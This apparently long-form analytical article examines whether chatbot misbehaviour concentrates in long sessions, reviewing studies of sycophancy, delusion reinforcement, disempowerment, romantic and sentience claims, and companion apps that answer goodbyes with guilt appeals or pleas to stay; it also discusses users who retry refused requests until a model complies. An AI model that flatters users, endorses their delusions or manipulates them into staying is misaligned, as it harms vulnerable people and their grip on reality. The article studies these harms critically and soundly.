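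Over the study's three months, emotional cues became less common or stayed level for most heavy users and increased for a small minority. This doesn't necessarily mean that heavy use is harmless for the majority, because people entered the group on a day of exceptional use, and such days tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone in the middle of a break-up might talk to ChatGPT all day, qualify as a heavy user, and feel better a month later regardless of what ChatGPT said. The minority's increase doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse either, since Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish its influence from events in the users' lives.

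The trial gives more information about heavy chatbot users because participants answered questionnaires before it began. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional cues in their conversations, but Phang and colleagues found that total time spent predicted these cues better than anything else they measured.

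People who reported less contact with family and friends at the start tended to use ChatGPT for longer (r = −0.09). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so initial social contact accounts for less than 1% of the variation in time spent. The longer people used ChatGPT, the more their contact with others tended to fall over the month, and this relationship was stronger (r = −0.217, or nearly 5% of the variation).

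A sceptic might suggest that isolated people simply used ChatGPT more and were already on a downward path. The published correlations make it possible to check the part about initial isolation. Write t for time, s for social contact at the start and c for its change. The correlation between time and change, with the starting level held constant, is

(r_tc − r_ts × r_sc) / √((1 − r_ts²)(1 − r_sc²))

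Isolated people tended to gain a little contact during the trial, while sociable people tended to lose some (r_sc = −0.069). Some of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move back towards the average. Putting the three numbers into the formula gives about −0.22, almost the same as before. So initial social contact, at least as the questionnaire measured it, doesn't explain why heavy users lost more contact.

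Other differences between heavy and light users could still explain these correlations, because the researchers randomised the version of ChatGPT and the task but not the time people spent using it. For example, a participant whose closest friend moved away in the second week would see fewer people and might well talk to ChatGPT more, but a questionnaire from the first day could not have recorded the move. Phang and colleagues present the correlations as exploratory and make no causal claim.

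The time people spent also depended on which version of ChatGPT they used. Fang and colleagues report averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. This complicates their finding that, after controlling for time spent, voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than text users. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice group, but someone who typed for that long was keener than most of the text group and may have differed in other ways too. Random assignment therefore no longer ensures that people with equal times in different groups are alike.

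The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so their baseline may already include some effect of ChatGPT. They also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely and with less social contact, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused either change.

### Psychosis risk goes with frequent use more clearly than with long sessions

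"Heavy use" can mean many sessions or long ones, and vulnerable people may be more drawn to one than the other. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. A standard questionnaire asked about 21 experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they were. Of the 846 respondents in the final sample who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough for Buck and Maheux to class them as at elevated risk. Only a clinician could establish how many of them were really at risk.

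| Respondent's report | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Typically spends more than 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |

People at elevated risk came back to the chatbot more often, but they did not clearly stay longer each time. The abstract gives a different impression because it lists use of more than 30 minutes a day among the habits that were significantly more common at elevated risk. The only question about duration was about a typical session, and the interval for its odds ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

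The interval also includes 2, so the survey is weak evidence that session length and psychosis risk are unrelated. Only 11% of users typically went beyond half an hour, and the analysis grouped someone who usually stopped after 40 minutes with someone who usually talked until dawn. A question about typical sessions would also miss someone who has one extreme session a month.

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but they were overrepresented among frequent users. Of the respondents who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the rest. Even if a model misbehaved only with people at elevated risk, and equally often with all of them, a rough estimate is that its misbehaviour rate would be just 1.8 times as high among frequent users as among the rest (47/26). This difference could not produce a fivefold gap on its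 own. However, the elevated-risk group includes both mild and severe cases, and people in an acute episode may be much more concentrated among the heaviest users than the group as a whole.

The two groups also used chatbots for different things. Psychosis risk correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it to automate tasks (0.15). In the elevated-risk group, 46% regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22% in the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to agree that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions (25% compared with 6%). Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell how many already had that suspicion before using a chatbot and how many developed it through use.

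### Vulnerability in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues judged vulnerability from what people wrote instead of asking them about it. They used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and it found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or immediate danger, in about 1 in 300. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Attachment to the chatbot and dependence on it were also associated with higher potential.

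We would expect this if the model does worse with vulnerable users. But the classifier rated whole conversations, so a rating of "severe" also reflects what the user wrote after Claude had influenced him. In one group of conversations about persecution, each at least 30 to 50 exchanges long, users went from suspicions to elaborate conspiracies while Claude kept confirming their beliefs. Some of these users might have seemed only mildly troubled in their first message. In most conversations with at least moderate potential to distort the user's view of reality, the problem got worse as the conversation went on.

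A classifier would also find more vulnerability in long conversations even if vulnerability had no effect on length, because users have more chances to reveal it. Someone who asks a single question about a tax form will look fine, even if they are as desperate as someone who mentions an eviction or a bereavement somewhere in 200 messages. The groups with severe vulnerability that Sharma and colleagues describe include conversations of 15 to more than 300 exchanges. This fits the idea that people in trouble stay longer, but the greater chance of disclosure could also contribute to the pattern.

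Rating only the user's opening messages would reduce both problems, but it would miss people who take an hour to say what is wrong. An analyst would probably want to see results based on the opening messages alone and on the full conversation.

Differences in topic could also explain part of the association. People in crisis are more likely to talk about relationships or health, where the potential for disempowerment is high for everyone, so some association could appear even if Claude treats vulnerable people no worse than others who discuss the same topics. Sharma and colleagues report the association across all topics together, so their results don't rule this out.

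They also warn that their rates may not hold for other chatbots, partly because different models attract different people. If a companionship app has more disempowering conversations than Claude, its audience could explain some of the difference.

### Users who persist after a refusal

Users who want something a model should refuse have their own reason to keep a conversation going. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, reasoning that a model should not empower such people. Their rates therefore exclude this group, which a company's count of all misbehaviour would normally include.

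Suppose a model complies with 2% of forbidden requests, whoever makes them. A user who gives up after one refusal succeeds 2% of the time, while one who is prepared to try 50 times succeeds 64% of the time. The persistent user's session is 32 times as likely to include a model failure, but the failure rate per forbidden request is 2% for both users. Stopping after a success doesn't change this rate, because it doesn't affect the attempts already made.

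Persistent users probably also learn from refusals and ask more skilfully the next time. The failure rate per request would then rise over the session because the requests had become harder to refuse. On a graph of failures by reply number, this would look the same as drift. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to give the model the late requests without the earlier conversation.

Persistent users don't necessarily have long sessions, because they can start a new conversation after each refusal. If the model refuses a user in 30 sessions and gives in during the 31st, he appears in the data as a frequent user with 31 short sessions, one of which contains a failure. An analyst who looked only at length would count this as a short-session failure and might underestimate how much worse long sessions are.

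It can also be hard to tell hostile users from distressed ones. A suicidal person may repeat a request after a refusal too, so a filter that treated repetition as adversarial would remove some of the people a safety team most needs to know about.

### Who has memory, and what it contains

The default setting for memory can affect which users have it, and so can bias a comparison of accounts with and without it. If memory is off until the user turns it on, accounts with memory will include many people who want the chatbot to know them. If it is on by default, accounts without memory will belong to people who turned it off, who might care about privacy or might fear surveillance because they are becoming paranoid. Memory could therefore appear to attract vulnerable users under one default and repel them under the other.

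There is some evidence that attached users seek out continuity. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which people treated Claude as a romantic partner. These users wrote their own "memory files", with names, anniversaries and a shared history, to preserve the partner's identity between sessions. They would presumably turn on a memory feature if they had one.

ChatGPT's custom instructions are another form of personalisation, in which users write down what it should know about them and how it should answer. Here, by contrast, Phang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in emotional cues between heavy voice users who had written such instructions and those who had not. But people also use custom instructions for practical purposes, such as asking for shorter answers, so any difference among the few who used them to create a companion may not have shown up in the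 comparison.

Even if every account had the same memory setting, heavier users would tend to have more stored in memory. Suppose a chatbot stores one personal fact for every 50 replies. After ten weeks, a user who receives 20 replies a week has 4 stored facts and one who receives 200 a week has 40. Comparing full memories with nearly empty ones therefore also means comparing heavy users with light ones. If the model misbehaves more often in accounts with fuller memories, the cause could be the stored facts or whatever led those people to use the chatbot so much.

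An analyst could compare users with the same number of past replies, but the memories stored in their accounts would still differ. One user's might include a nut allergy and another's a suspicion about his neighbours. Stored memory is partly a record of the user's vulnerability, and can contain much more evidence of it than the session under study.

Neither of the large studies can separate these possibilities. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation without linking it to the same person's earlier ones. In the ChatGPT trial, memory was available in every arm. Phang and colleagues suggest that a future trial could require some participants to personalise ChatGPT and forbid others to do so, so that participants would not choose the setting themselves. To account for what accumulates in memory, the researchers would also have to control its contents, as some experiments on memory do.

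### Who ends up in the data

If users donate some kinds of session more often than others, an archive can show the reverse of the real pattern. Suppose 1% of 10,000 short sessions and 5% of 10,000 long ones contain misbehaviour. Users donate 10% of the sessions that are long, contain misbehaviour or both, because these seem worth a researcher's time, but only 0.1% of the others. The archive would then hold about 20 short sessions, half of them with misbehaviour, and 1,000 long ones, 5% of them with misbehaviour.

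| | Short sessions | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions with misbehaviour | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |
| Donated sessions with misbehaviour | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Misbehaviour is five times as common in long sessions as in short ones, but in the donated archive it is ten times as common in short sessions. This is because people donate long sessions just because they are long, while almost nobody donates a short session unless something went wrong in it.

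Some kinds of selection do less damage. Suppose instead that people donate 10% of sessions with misbehaviour and 1% of those without, whatever their length. Misbehaviour would still be much more common in the archive than among all sessions, but in both, the odds of it would be 5.2 times as high in long sessions as in short ones. Medical researchers rely on the same property when they compare patients who have a disease with people who don't. The ratio stays the same only if length doesn't itself affect who donates, which is hard to believe of people who have spent months talking to a chatbot.

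Moore and colleagues could only study people who had kept their chat logs, were well enough to send them and trusted strangers with them. Someone whose delusion includes the researchers won't take part. The logs are still useful for studying how a chatbot responds to a certain kind of message, because that question depends less directly on how common such users are.

User feedback is a much larger source with a similar problem. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

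The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change caused by the new models alone should have appeared more suddenly. Signs of vulnerability in the rated conversations also rose substantially. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people in general had become that much more vulnerable within months. Users may instead have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback.

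A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate of disempowering conversations also rose within the riskiest topics. But the mix of rated conversations can change within a topic too. Suppose users rate 1,000 health conversations in a month, 500 of them to complain about a factual error, and 50 of the other 500 are disempowering. The rate is 5%. If a new model stops making factual errors, those 500 complaints disappear and the rate rises to 50 in 500, or 10%. The new model caused this increase only in the sense that it gave users fewer other reasons to rate conversations.

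Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. A company that looked for misbehaviour among its thumbs-down ratings would therefore tend to find cases that users had recognised as harmful and miss many in which the chatbot had convinced them.

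## Does the chatbot's own behaviour make sessions longer?

If bad replies persuade people to stay, long sessions will contain more bad replies even when all users are alike and the model never gets worse. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 replies, both early and late in a session. Users quit with probability 0.10 after each reply until they get a bad one, which flatters or intrigues them enough to lower that probability to 0.03 for the rest of the session.

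| | Sessions of up to 10 replies | Sessions of more than 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving replies per 1,000 | 4 | 19 |
| Misbehaving first replies per 1,000 | 4 | 74 |

Every number in the table would be 10 if bad replies had no effect on quitting, but long sessions have about five times the rate of bad replies that short ones do. This is because people who get a bad reply early tend to stay, while most of the others soon leave. The gap is even wider among first replies. All the users in this example are identical, yet an analyst who compared first replies to check for user selection would conclude that more vulnerable people had the long sessions.

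The order of the replies can reveal this kind of feedback. Across all sessions still going, the misbehaviour rate stays at 10 per 1,000 at every reply number, whereas drift or user selection would make it rise. Within the sessions that go past 50 replies, the rate falls from 74 per 1,000 at the first reply to 10 after the fiftieth. Real data would mix these patterns, and the drop in the probability of quitting from 0.10 to 0.03 is invented, so the example doesn't show how much real replies prolong sessions.

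### Romantic messages in 19 people's chat logs

Some evidence comes from an archive of 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm. Many of these people belonged to a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so every comparison is among people already affected. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, but it probably wasn't a single sitting, because ChatGPT users can reopen old conversations.

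The team drew up 28 codes, or labels, for what a message contained. The codes covered flattery, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. One of Google's Gemini models read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted.

To check Gemini's labels, the researchers rated 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three people rating each message. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority. These are respectable values for categories this hard to define, but the majority rejected 116 of Gemini's 299 positive labels in the sample.

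The quality of the labels varied widely between codes. People confirmed 11 of 12 labels for romantic interest from the chatbot and 13 of 14 for claims of sentience, but only 4 of 13 for attributing grand significance to the user and 5 of 14 for misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities. These figures are rough, with 20 messages per code, but the findings about romance and sentience rest on much better labels than the other two.

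Moore and colleagues then asked how much longer a conversation went on after a message with a given code. For each code, they fitted the regression

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁c + β₂f + error

where c is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the fraction of the conversation completed. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio between the remaining lengths after messages with and without the code. After messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the remainder was more than twice as long.

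The article gives inconsistent figures for how much longer conversations continued after claims of sentience. The text describes them as "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer. The figure caption lists these claims among the codes after which the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. If so, both support an increase of at least 50%.

### Why the regression cannot show which came first

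A message that comes a fraction f of the way through a conversation of L messages has L(1 − f) messages after it. For a fixed f, the number remaining is proportional to the total length, which includes the messages before it.

Suppose conversations without romance run to 100 messages and conversations with it run to 400. Halfway through, 50 messages remain in the first kind and 200 in the second. At the 95% mark, 5 and 20 remain, so the ratio is still 4. Even if the first declaration of love came at message 380, after days of conversation about something else, a comparison at the same relative position would find four times as many messages remaining. So the regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations, which could be because romance keeps people talking or because people who talk for long enough eventually turn to romance.

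Using the message number instead of the fraction would help. An analyst could take all conversations that reached message 50, separate those with a romantic reply at that point from those without one, and count the messages that followed. Both groups would then have the same number of messages before the comparison starts. But a user already in love with the chatbot might still prompt the romantic reply and stay longer, so the comparison would establish the order of events without removing confounding.

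The regression also has no term for the participant. Moore and colleagues clustered the standard errors by participant, but that doesn't change the estimate. If one person writes love letters in very long conversations and another discusses physics in short ones, the difference in length between their conversations counts towards the estimated effect of romance.

The chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 45,000 messages, more than a fifth of all they sent, but the share averaged only 9.1% across participants. The romantic messages were therefore concentrated in the largest logs. Three participants supplied 57% of all messages, and their median conversations had 31, 106 and 196 messages, compared with 14 in the whole archive. For claims of sentience, the share of all chatbot messages (about 24%) is much closer to the average across participants (about 21%), so the heaviest users affect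 that figure less.

A separate analysis looked at the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. In those messages, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The user's message clearly came first in these cases. But the usual rate was measured across the whole archive, including people who never expressed romantic interest in a chatbot, so some of the increase again reflects differences between users.

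The abstract's wording is suitably cautious, saying that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". But the article's conclusion states that relational themes promoted extremely long conversations, which this analysis can't support. That is still a reasonable suspicion, and an experiment could test it.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Researchers can establish whether a chatbot's behaviour lengthens a session by choosing its reply at random and measuring whether the user stays. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this when users tried to leave. They first audited six companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list and recorded the app's reply.

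Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was emotionally manipulative. The manipulative answers included appeals to guilt, hints at a secret, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. The share of manipulative answers was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The headline figure of 37.4% is an average that excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

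Troubled or clingy users can't explain these replies, because GPT-4o played the user under the same instructions on every app. A long chat history can't explain them either, since the goodbye came after only four exchanges. The differences between apps are harder to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers tested randomly chosen popular characters. Members of the public write many of those, so the figures reflect the characters as well as the companies' models.

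In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them the required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned messages, and people could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average seconds until the user left | Average further messages from the user |
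|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to say first | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the polite one, and because users were randomly assigned, differences between them are very unlikely to explain this. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by up to 14 times, though the averages in their table give nearly 16 for messages. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote back after a polite farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective answer added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9%.

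Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written at least once more, and in 75.4% of them the user repeated that they were going. Questionnaires linked the extra messages after the "one more thing" answer to curiosity, and those after the other answers to anger. The researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence that the answers led to extra messages, because the researchers assigned the answers at random but not the feelings.

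A further experiment with 1,160 people also assigned the length of the conversation, which is unusual. Participants talked for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, then received either a neutral farewell or the promise of one more thing. The promise worked equally well after both lengths, and people who had talked for longer were no slower to leave. This suggests that the tactic can work without a relationship between user and chatbot, although 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor substitute for months of nightly conversation.

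A single delayed goodbye can't turn a session of 20 replies into one of 200. Delays could matter more if they happened every time the user tried to leave, although people might also learn to ignore them. Participants in the experiment had no pressing reason to go, since the researchers had told them when to say goodbye, while a real user may have a train to catch. Many users also leave without saying goodbye, which gives the chatbot no farewell to respond to. In three sets of real conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. The share exceeded half in the most engaged conversations, but some of that increase arises because the researchers counted a farewell anywhere in the conversation, and longer conversations have more chances to include one.

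Some replies that keep users in a conversation may also make them more likely to stop using the app later. In a survey experiment with 1,137 people, imagining a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm raised the average intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, and imagining one in which it begs the user to stay raised it to 70. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people in the conversation longest, had no such effect. A company that tested replies for engagement would therefore have little commercial reason to remove that reply.

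These experiments show that a chatbot's reply can lengthen a session. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test declarations of love or claims of sentience in the middle of a conversation, so we can't conclude from their work that either has this effect. Their result makes it more plausible that the chatbot's behaviour lengthened the sessions in the chat logs, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the doubling in those logs is due to the chatbot.

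### How belief could feed back into use

Someone might also stay because the conversation has changed what he believes, as Ben did when his chatbot agreed that his colleagues were laughing at him. Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of loop bidirectional belief amplification. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like agreement, so the chatbots learn to agree. Because they sound fluent and confident, the user can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

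On this account, a user who sees the chatbot as a friend may also withdraw from people who would have doubted his theory. He then has more time for the chatbot and fewer chances to hear that he is wrong. This loop would make sessions longer as well as worse.

Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be more susceptible than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them, which would keep them from the human contact that might help. So user selection and feedback may occur together, because the people most likely to start long sessions may also be the ones the chatbot's replies change most.

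### A model in which rational users spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only vulnerable or careless people can get caught in such a loop. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. In the simulations, the true claim is that they are safe.

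Each round has four steps. The user voices an opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time. The chatbot then privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the truth. Next, with probability π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly. Finally, the user updates her belief, assuming the report was honest.

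Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as her becoming 99% sure of the falsehood. That takes 12 more reports in its favour than against it, which happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an honest chatbot.

Sycophancy changes this by making the evidence depend on what she already thinks. If b is her current confidence in the truth, the chance that the next report favours the truth is

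πb + 0.6(1 − π)

With π = 0.5, the chance that the next report points to the truth is 55% at the start, so the conversation tends towards the truth. If two misleading reports in a row lower her confidence to 31%, that chance drops to 45%, and the conversation tends towards the falsehood. Each further misleading report makes another more likely. Two identical users can therefore end up certain of opposite things, depending on luck in the first few rounds.

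Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot even at π = 0.1, and half of the conversations spiralled at π = 1, when the reports contained no information about the world. They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random instead of tailoring them to the user. It produced fewer spirals at every π above zero, so tailoring adds to the harm done by the falsehoods themselves.

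Forcing the chatbot to be truthful helped but was not enough, because it could still choose which truth to report. Given two pieces of evidence, at least one favours the falsehood 64% of the time, whereas one picked at random does so 40% of the time. A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and estimated how often it did, spiralled much less, but still more often than with an honest chatbot when the rate of flattery, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was so frequent that she noticed it. When the chatbot was truthful and the user was forewarned, spirals were still more common than the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards, apparently because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

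A simulation like this can prove that something is possible. If spirals arise even when users are identical and perfectly rational, vulnerability isn't necessary for them, and a spiral doesn't by itself show that the user was ill or foolish beforehand. Because the researchers set the level of sycophancy, π, themselves, their results can also show that sycophancy causes spirals in the simulation. The results can't show how often real people spiral, because the simulated users and chatbots may not closely resemble real ones.

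Chandra and colleagues argue that ideal reasoners set an upper limit on how robust people can be, which seems too strong. The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, while a real person who reasons less well can still ask a doctor or end the conversation. The unwarned user is also ideal only in a narrow sense, because she reasons flawlessly from a false belief about the chatbot.

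Every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds, so the simulation can't show whether sycophancy makes people stay. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it covers beliefs but not symptoms such as spending excessive time with the chatbot. It still suggests another reason why delusions might be concentrated in long sessions. The unwarned user can't reach 99% certainty in fewer than 12 rounds, so a spiral never appears in a shorter conversation, even though the chatbot is equally sycophantic throughout. As she voices the falsehood more often, the chatbot also endorses it more often, so a count of delusional replies would rise over the session without any change in the chatbot's rule for choosing them.

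### Evidence for the loop, and what would count against it

The main rival explanation is that the delusion would have run the same course without the chatbot. People have built delusions around radio and television, and the broadcasts need not have caused their illness. A chatbot that endorses a delusion may likewise be supplying material for an illness that had already begun.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compared these explanations using the same archive of 19 people. A language model had marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers estimated how much each such message raised the odds of another, from the same speaker or the other, and how quickly this influence faded. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot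 had no influence on the user.

The user's influence on the chatbot was initially much stronger than the chatbot's on the user (5.68 versus 1.25 on the log-odds scale), but it halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's took 0.81 turns to halve. Each speaker's influence on their own later messages lasted longer, halving in about two and a half turns. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages had the largest influence, roughly tripling the odds that its later replies would be delusional. This looks more like the chatbot drifting than wearing down its user, and it fits the *DelusionEval* replays, in which a longer history made delusional replies more common.

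Mehta and colleagues caution that one thing can predict another without causing it, and this could have happened in their data in at least two ways. First, the labels for users' messages were imperfect, and the majority of human raters disagreed with about a third of the positive ones. If a user hints at a delusion too subtly for the classifier but the chatbot picks it up, the chatbot's reply will predict the user's next message because it reflects what he already believed. Second, the classifier read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The estimated influence between speakers is concentrated in these same few turns.

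A user and a chatbot can influence each other without producing a spiral. Suppose that 10 extra points of conviction in the user add 5 points to the chatbot's endorsement, and 10 extra points of endorsement add 5 to the user's conviction. If a bad day at work raises the user's conviction by 10 points, the loop adds another 2.5, then 0.6, and the total increase settles at about 13. If each 10-point rise added 9 points instead of 5, the same bad day would raise conviction by about 53 points. The account of Dohnány and colleagues therefore requires strong influence in both directions.

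The clearest evidence against the account would be that users' convictions changed in the same way whether the chatbot endorsed their ideas or answered neutrally. Neutral answers would make a better comparison than contradiction, because contradicting a delusion often fails, and a chatbot that argued might do no better than one that agreed. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run such an experiment on delusions, but researchers could try it with milder beliefs. They would have to decide in advance which users they expect to be susceptible. Otherwise, a defender of the account could always say that a user who didn't spiral wasn't vulnerable enough.

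There is already some evidence against the part about attachment. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of a general-knowledge task in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. If the same is true of delusions, a chatbot that never claimed to feel anything could still be persuasive, and banning romantic talk might shorten some sessions but do little to stop delusions from growing.

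## What can matching remove, and how much hidden selection could remain?

If researchers know which users are distressed, they can correct for user selection with simple arithmetic. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies to calm users and 5 of every 1,000 replies to distressed ones, regardless of session length. Distressed users receive 5% of the replies in short sessions and 40% of those in long ones. The crude rate, which ignores the kind of user, is 1.2 per 1,000 in short sessions (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) and 2.6 per 1,000 in long ones (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5), so misbehaviour is 2.17 times as common in long sessions.

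Stratification compares long and short sessions separately for each kind of user. Here the ratio is 1 for both calm and distressed users, so length has no effect on either group. Standardisation combines these comparisons into a single figure by giving long and short sessions the same mix of users. If distressed users received 5% of the replies in long sessions, as they do in short ones, both rates would be 1.2 per 1,000 and the standardised ratio would be 1.

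A real effect of length survives this correction. Suppose long sessions raise both rates by half.

| Misbehaving replies per 1,000 | Calm users | Distressed users | Crude rate | Rate with the short-session mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Long sessions, if length has no effect | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Long sessions, if length raises both rates by half | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

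In the last row, the crude ratio is 3.25 (3.9/1.2) and the standardised ratio is 1.5 (1.8/1.2). The crude ratio is the true effect, 1.5, multiplied by the distortion from user selection, 2.17.

The choice of mix matters when length affects some users more than others. Suppose long sessions double the rate for distressed users, from 5 to 10, and leave calm users' rate unchanged. The standardised ratio is then 1.21 with the short-session mix and 1.77 with the long-session mix. Both are correct. The lower figure estimates how much the rate would rise if the people who now have short sessions had long ones. The higher figure compares long with short sessions for the people who now have long ones, so it is more useful to a company considering a cap on long sessions.

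### Matching and propensity scores

Users differ in many ways, and just ten yes-or-no characteristics divide them into 1,024 groups, many of them empty. Matching looks for a similar short session to pair with each long one, then compares the pairs, so it doesn't need data in every group.

Researchers often judge similarity with a propensity score, which is the probability of the exposure given a person's measured characteristics:

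e(x) = P(long session | x)

In the example above, suppose long and short sessions contain equal numbers of replies. A reply to a distressed user then has an 89% chance of belonging to a long session (40/45), and a reply to a calm user has a 39% chance (60/155). These probabilities are the scores. With one characteristic, the score only relabels the two groups, but it can also reduce a hundred characteristics to one number. Two people with the same score may have little in common, but across everyone with that score, the measured characteristics have the same distribution in long and short sessions. Comparing people with equal scores therefore removes confounding by those characteristics.

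*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) applies the method to customer service at Alibaba. The researchers compared chats that an AI handled under human supervision with chats that people handled alone. They matched 11,069 of the 11,507 AI chats with human-only chats that began with similar customer frustration and urgency, concerned the same category of problem and went to a worker with a similar record. The pairs showed no systematic differences on 14 characteristics. Measuring frustration at the start was important because neither the AI nor the worker could yet have changed it.

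In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used propensity scores to study users of the companion app Replika. They measured what users wrote on Reddit, not chatbot misbehaviour, but they faced the same problem of who chooses to use a chatbot. They identified 3,451 active Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They drew comparison users from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and two general forums, one about films and one about cute animals.

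Yuan and colleagues based the scores on how much people posted, the 500 most common words, psychological categories of language, and signs of depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness, grief and suicidal thoughts. They divided the range of scores into 100 strata and compared users within each. They checked the result using the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. The largest difference fell from 0.42 to 0.23, just below their limit of 0.25, so the groups still differed by almost a quarter of a standard deviation on at least one characteristic.

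| Signs in Reddit posts | Replika users compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
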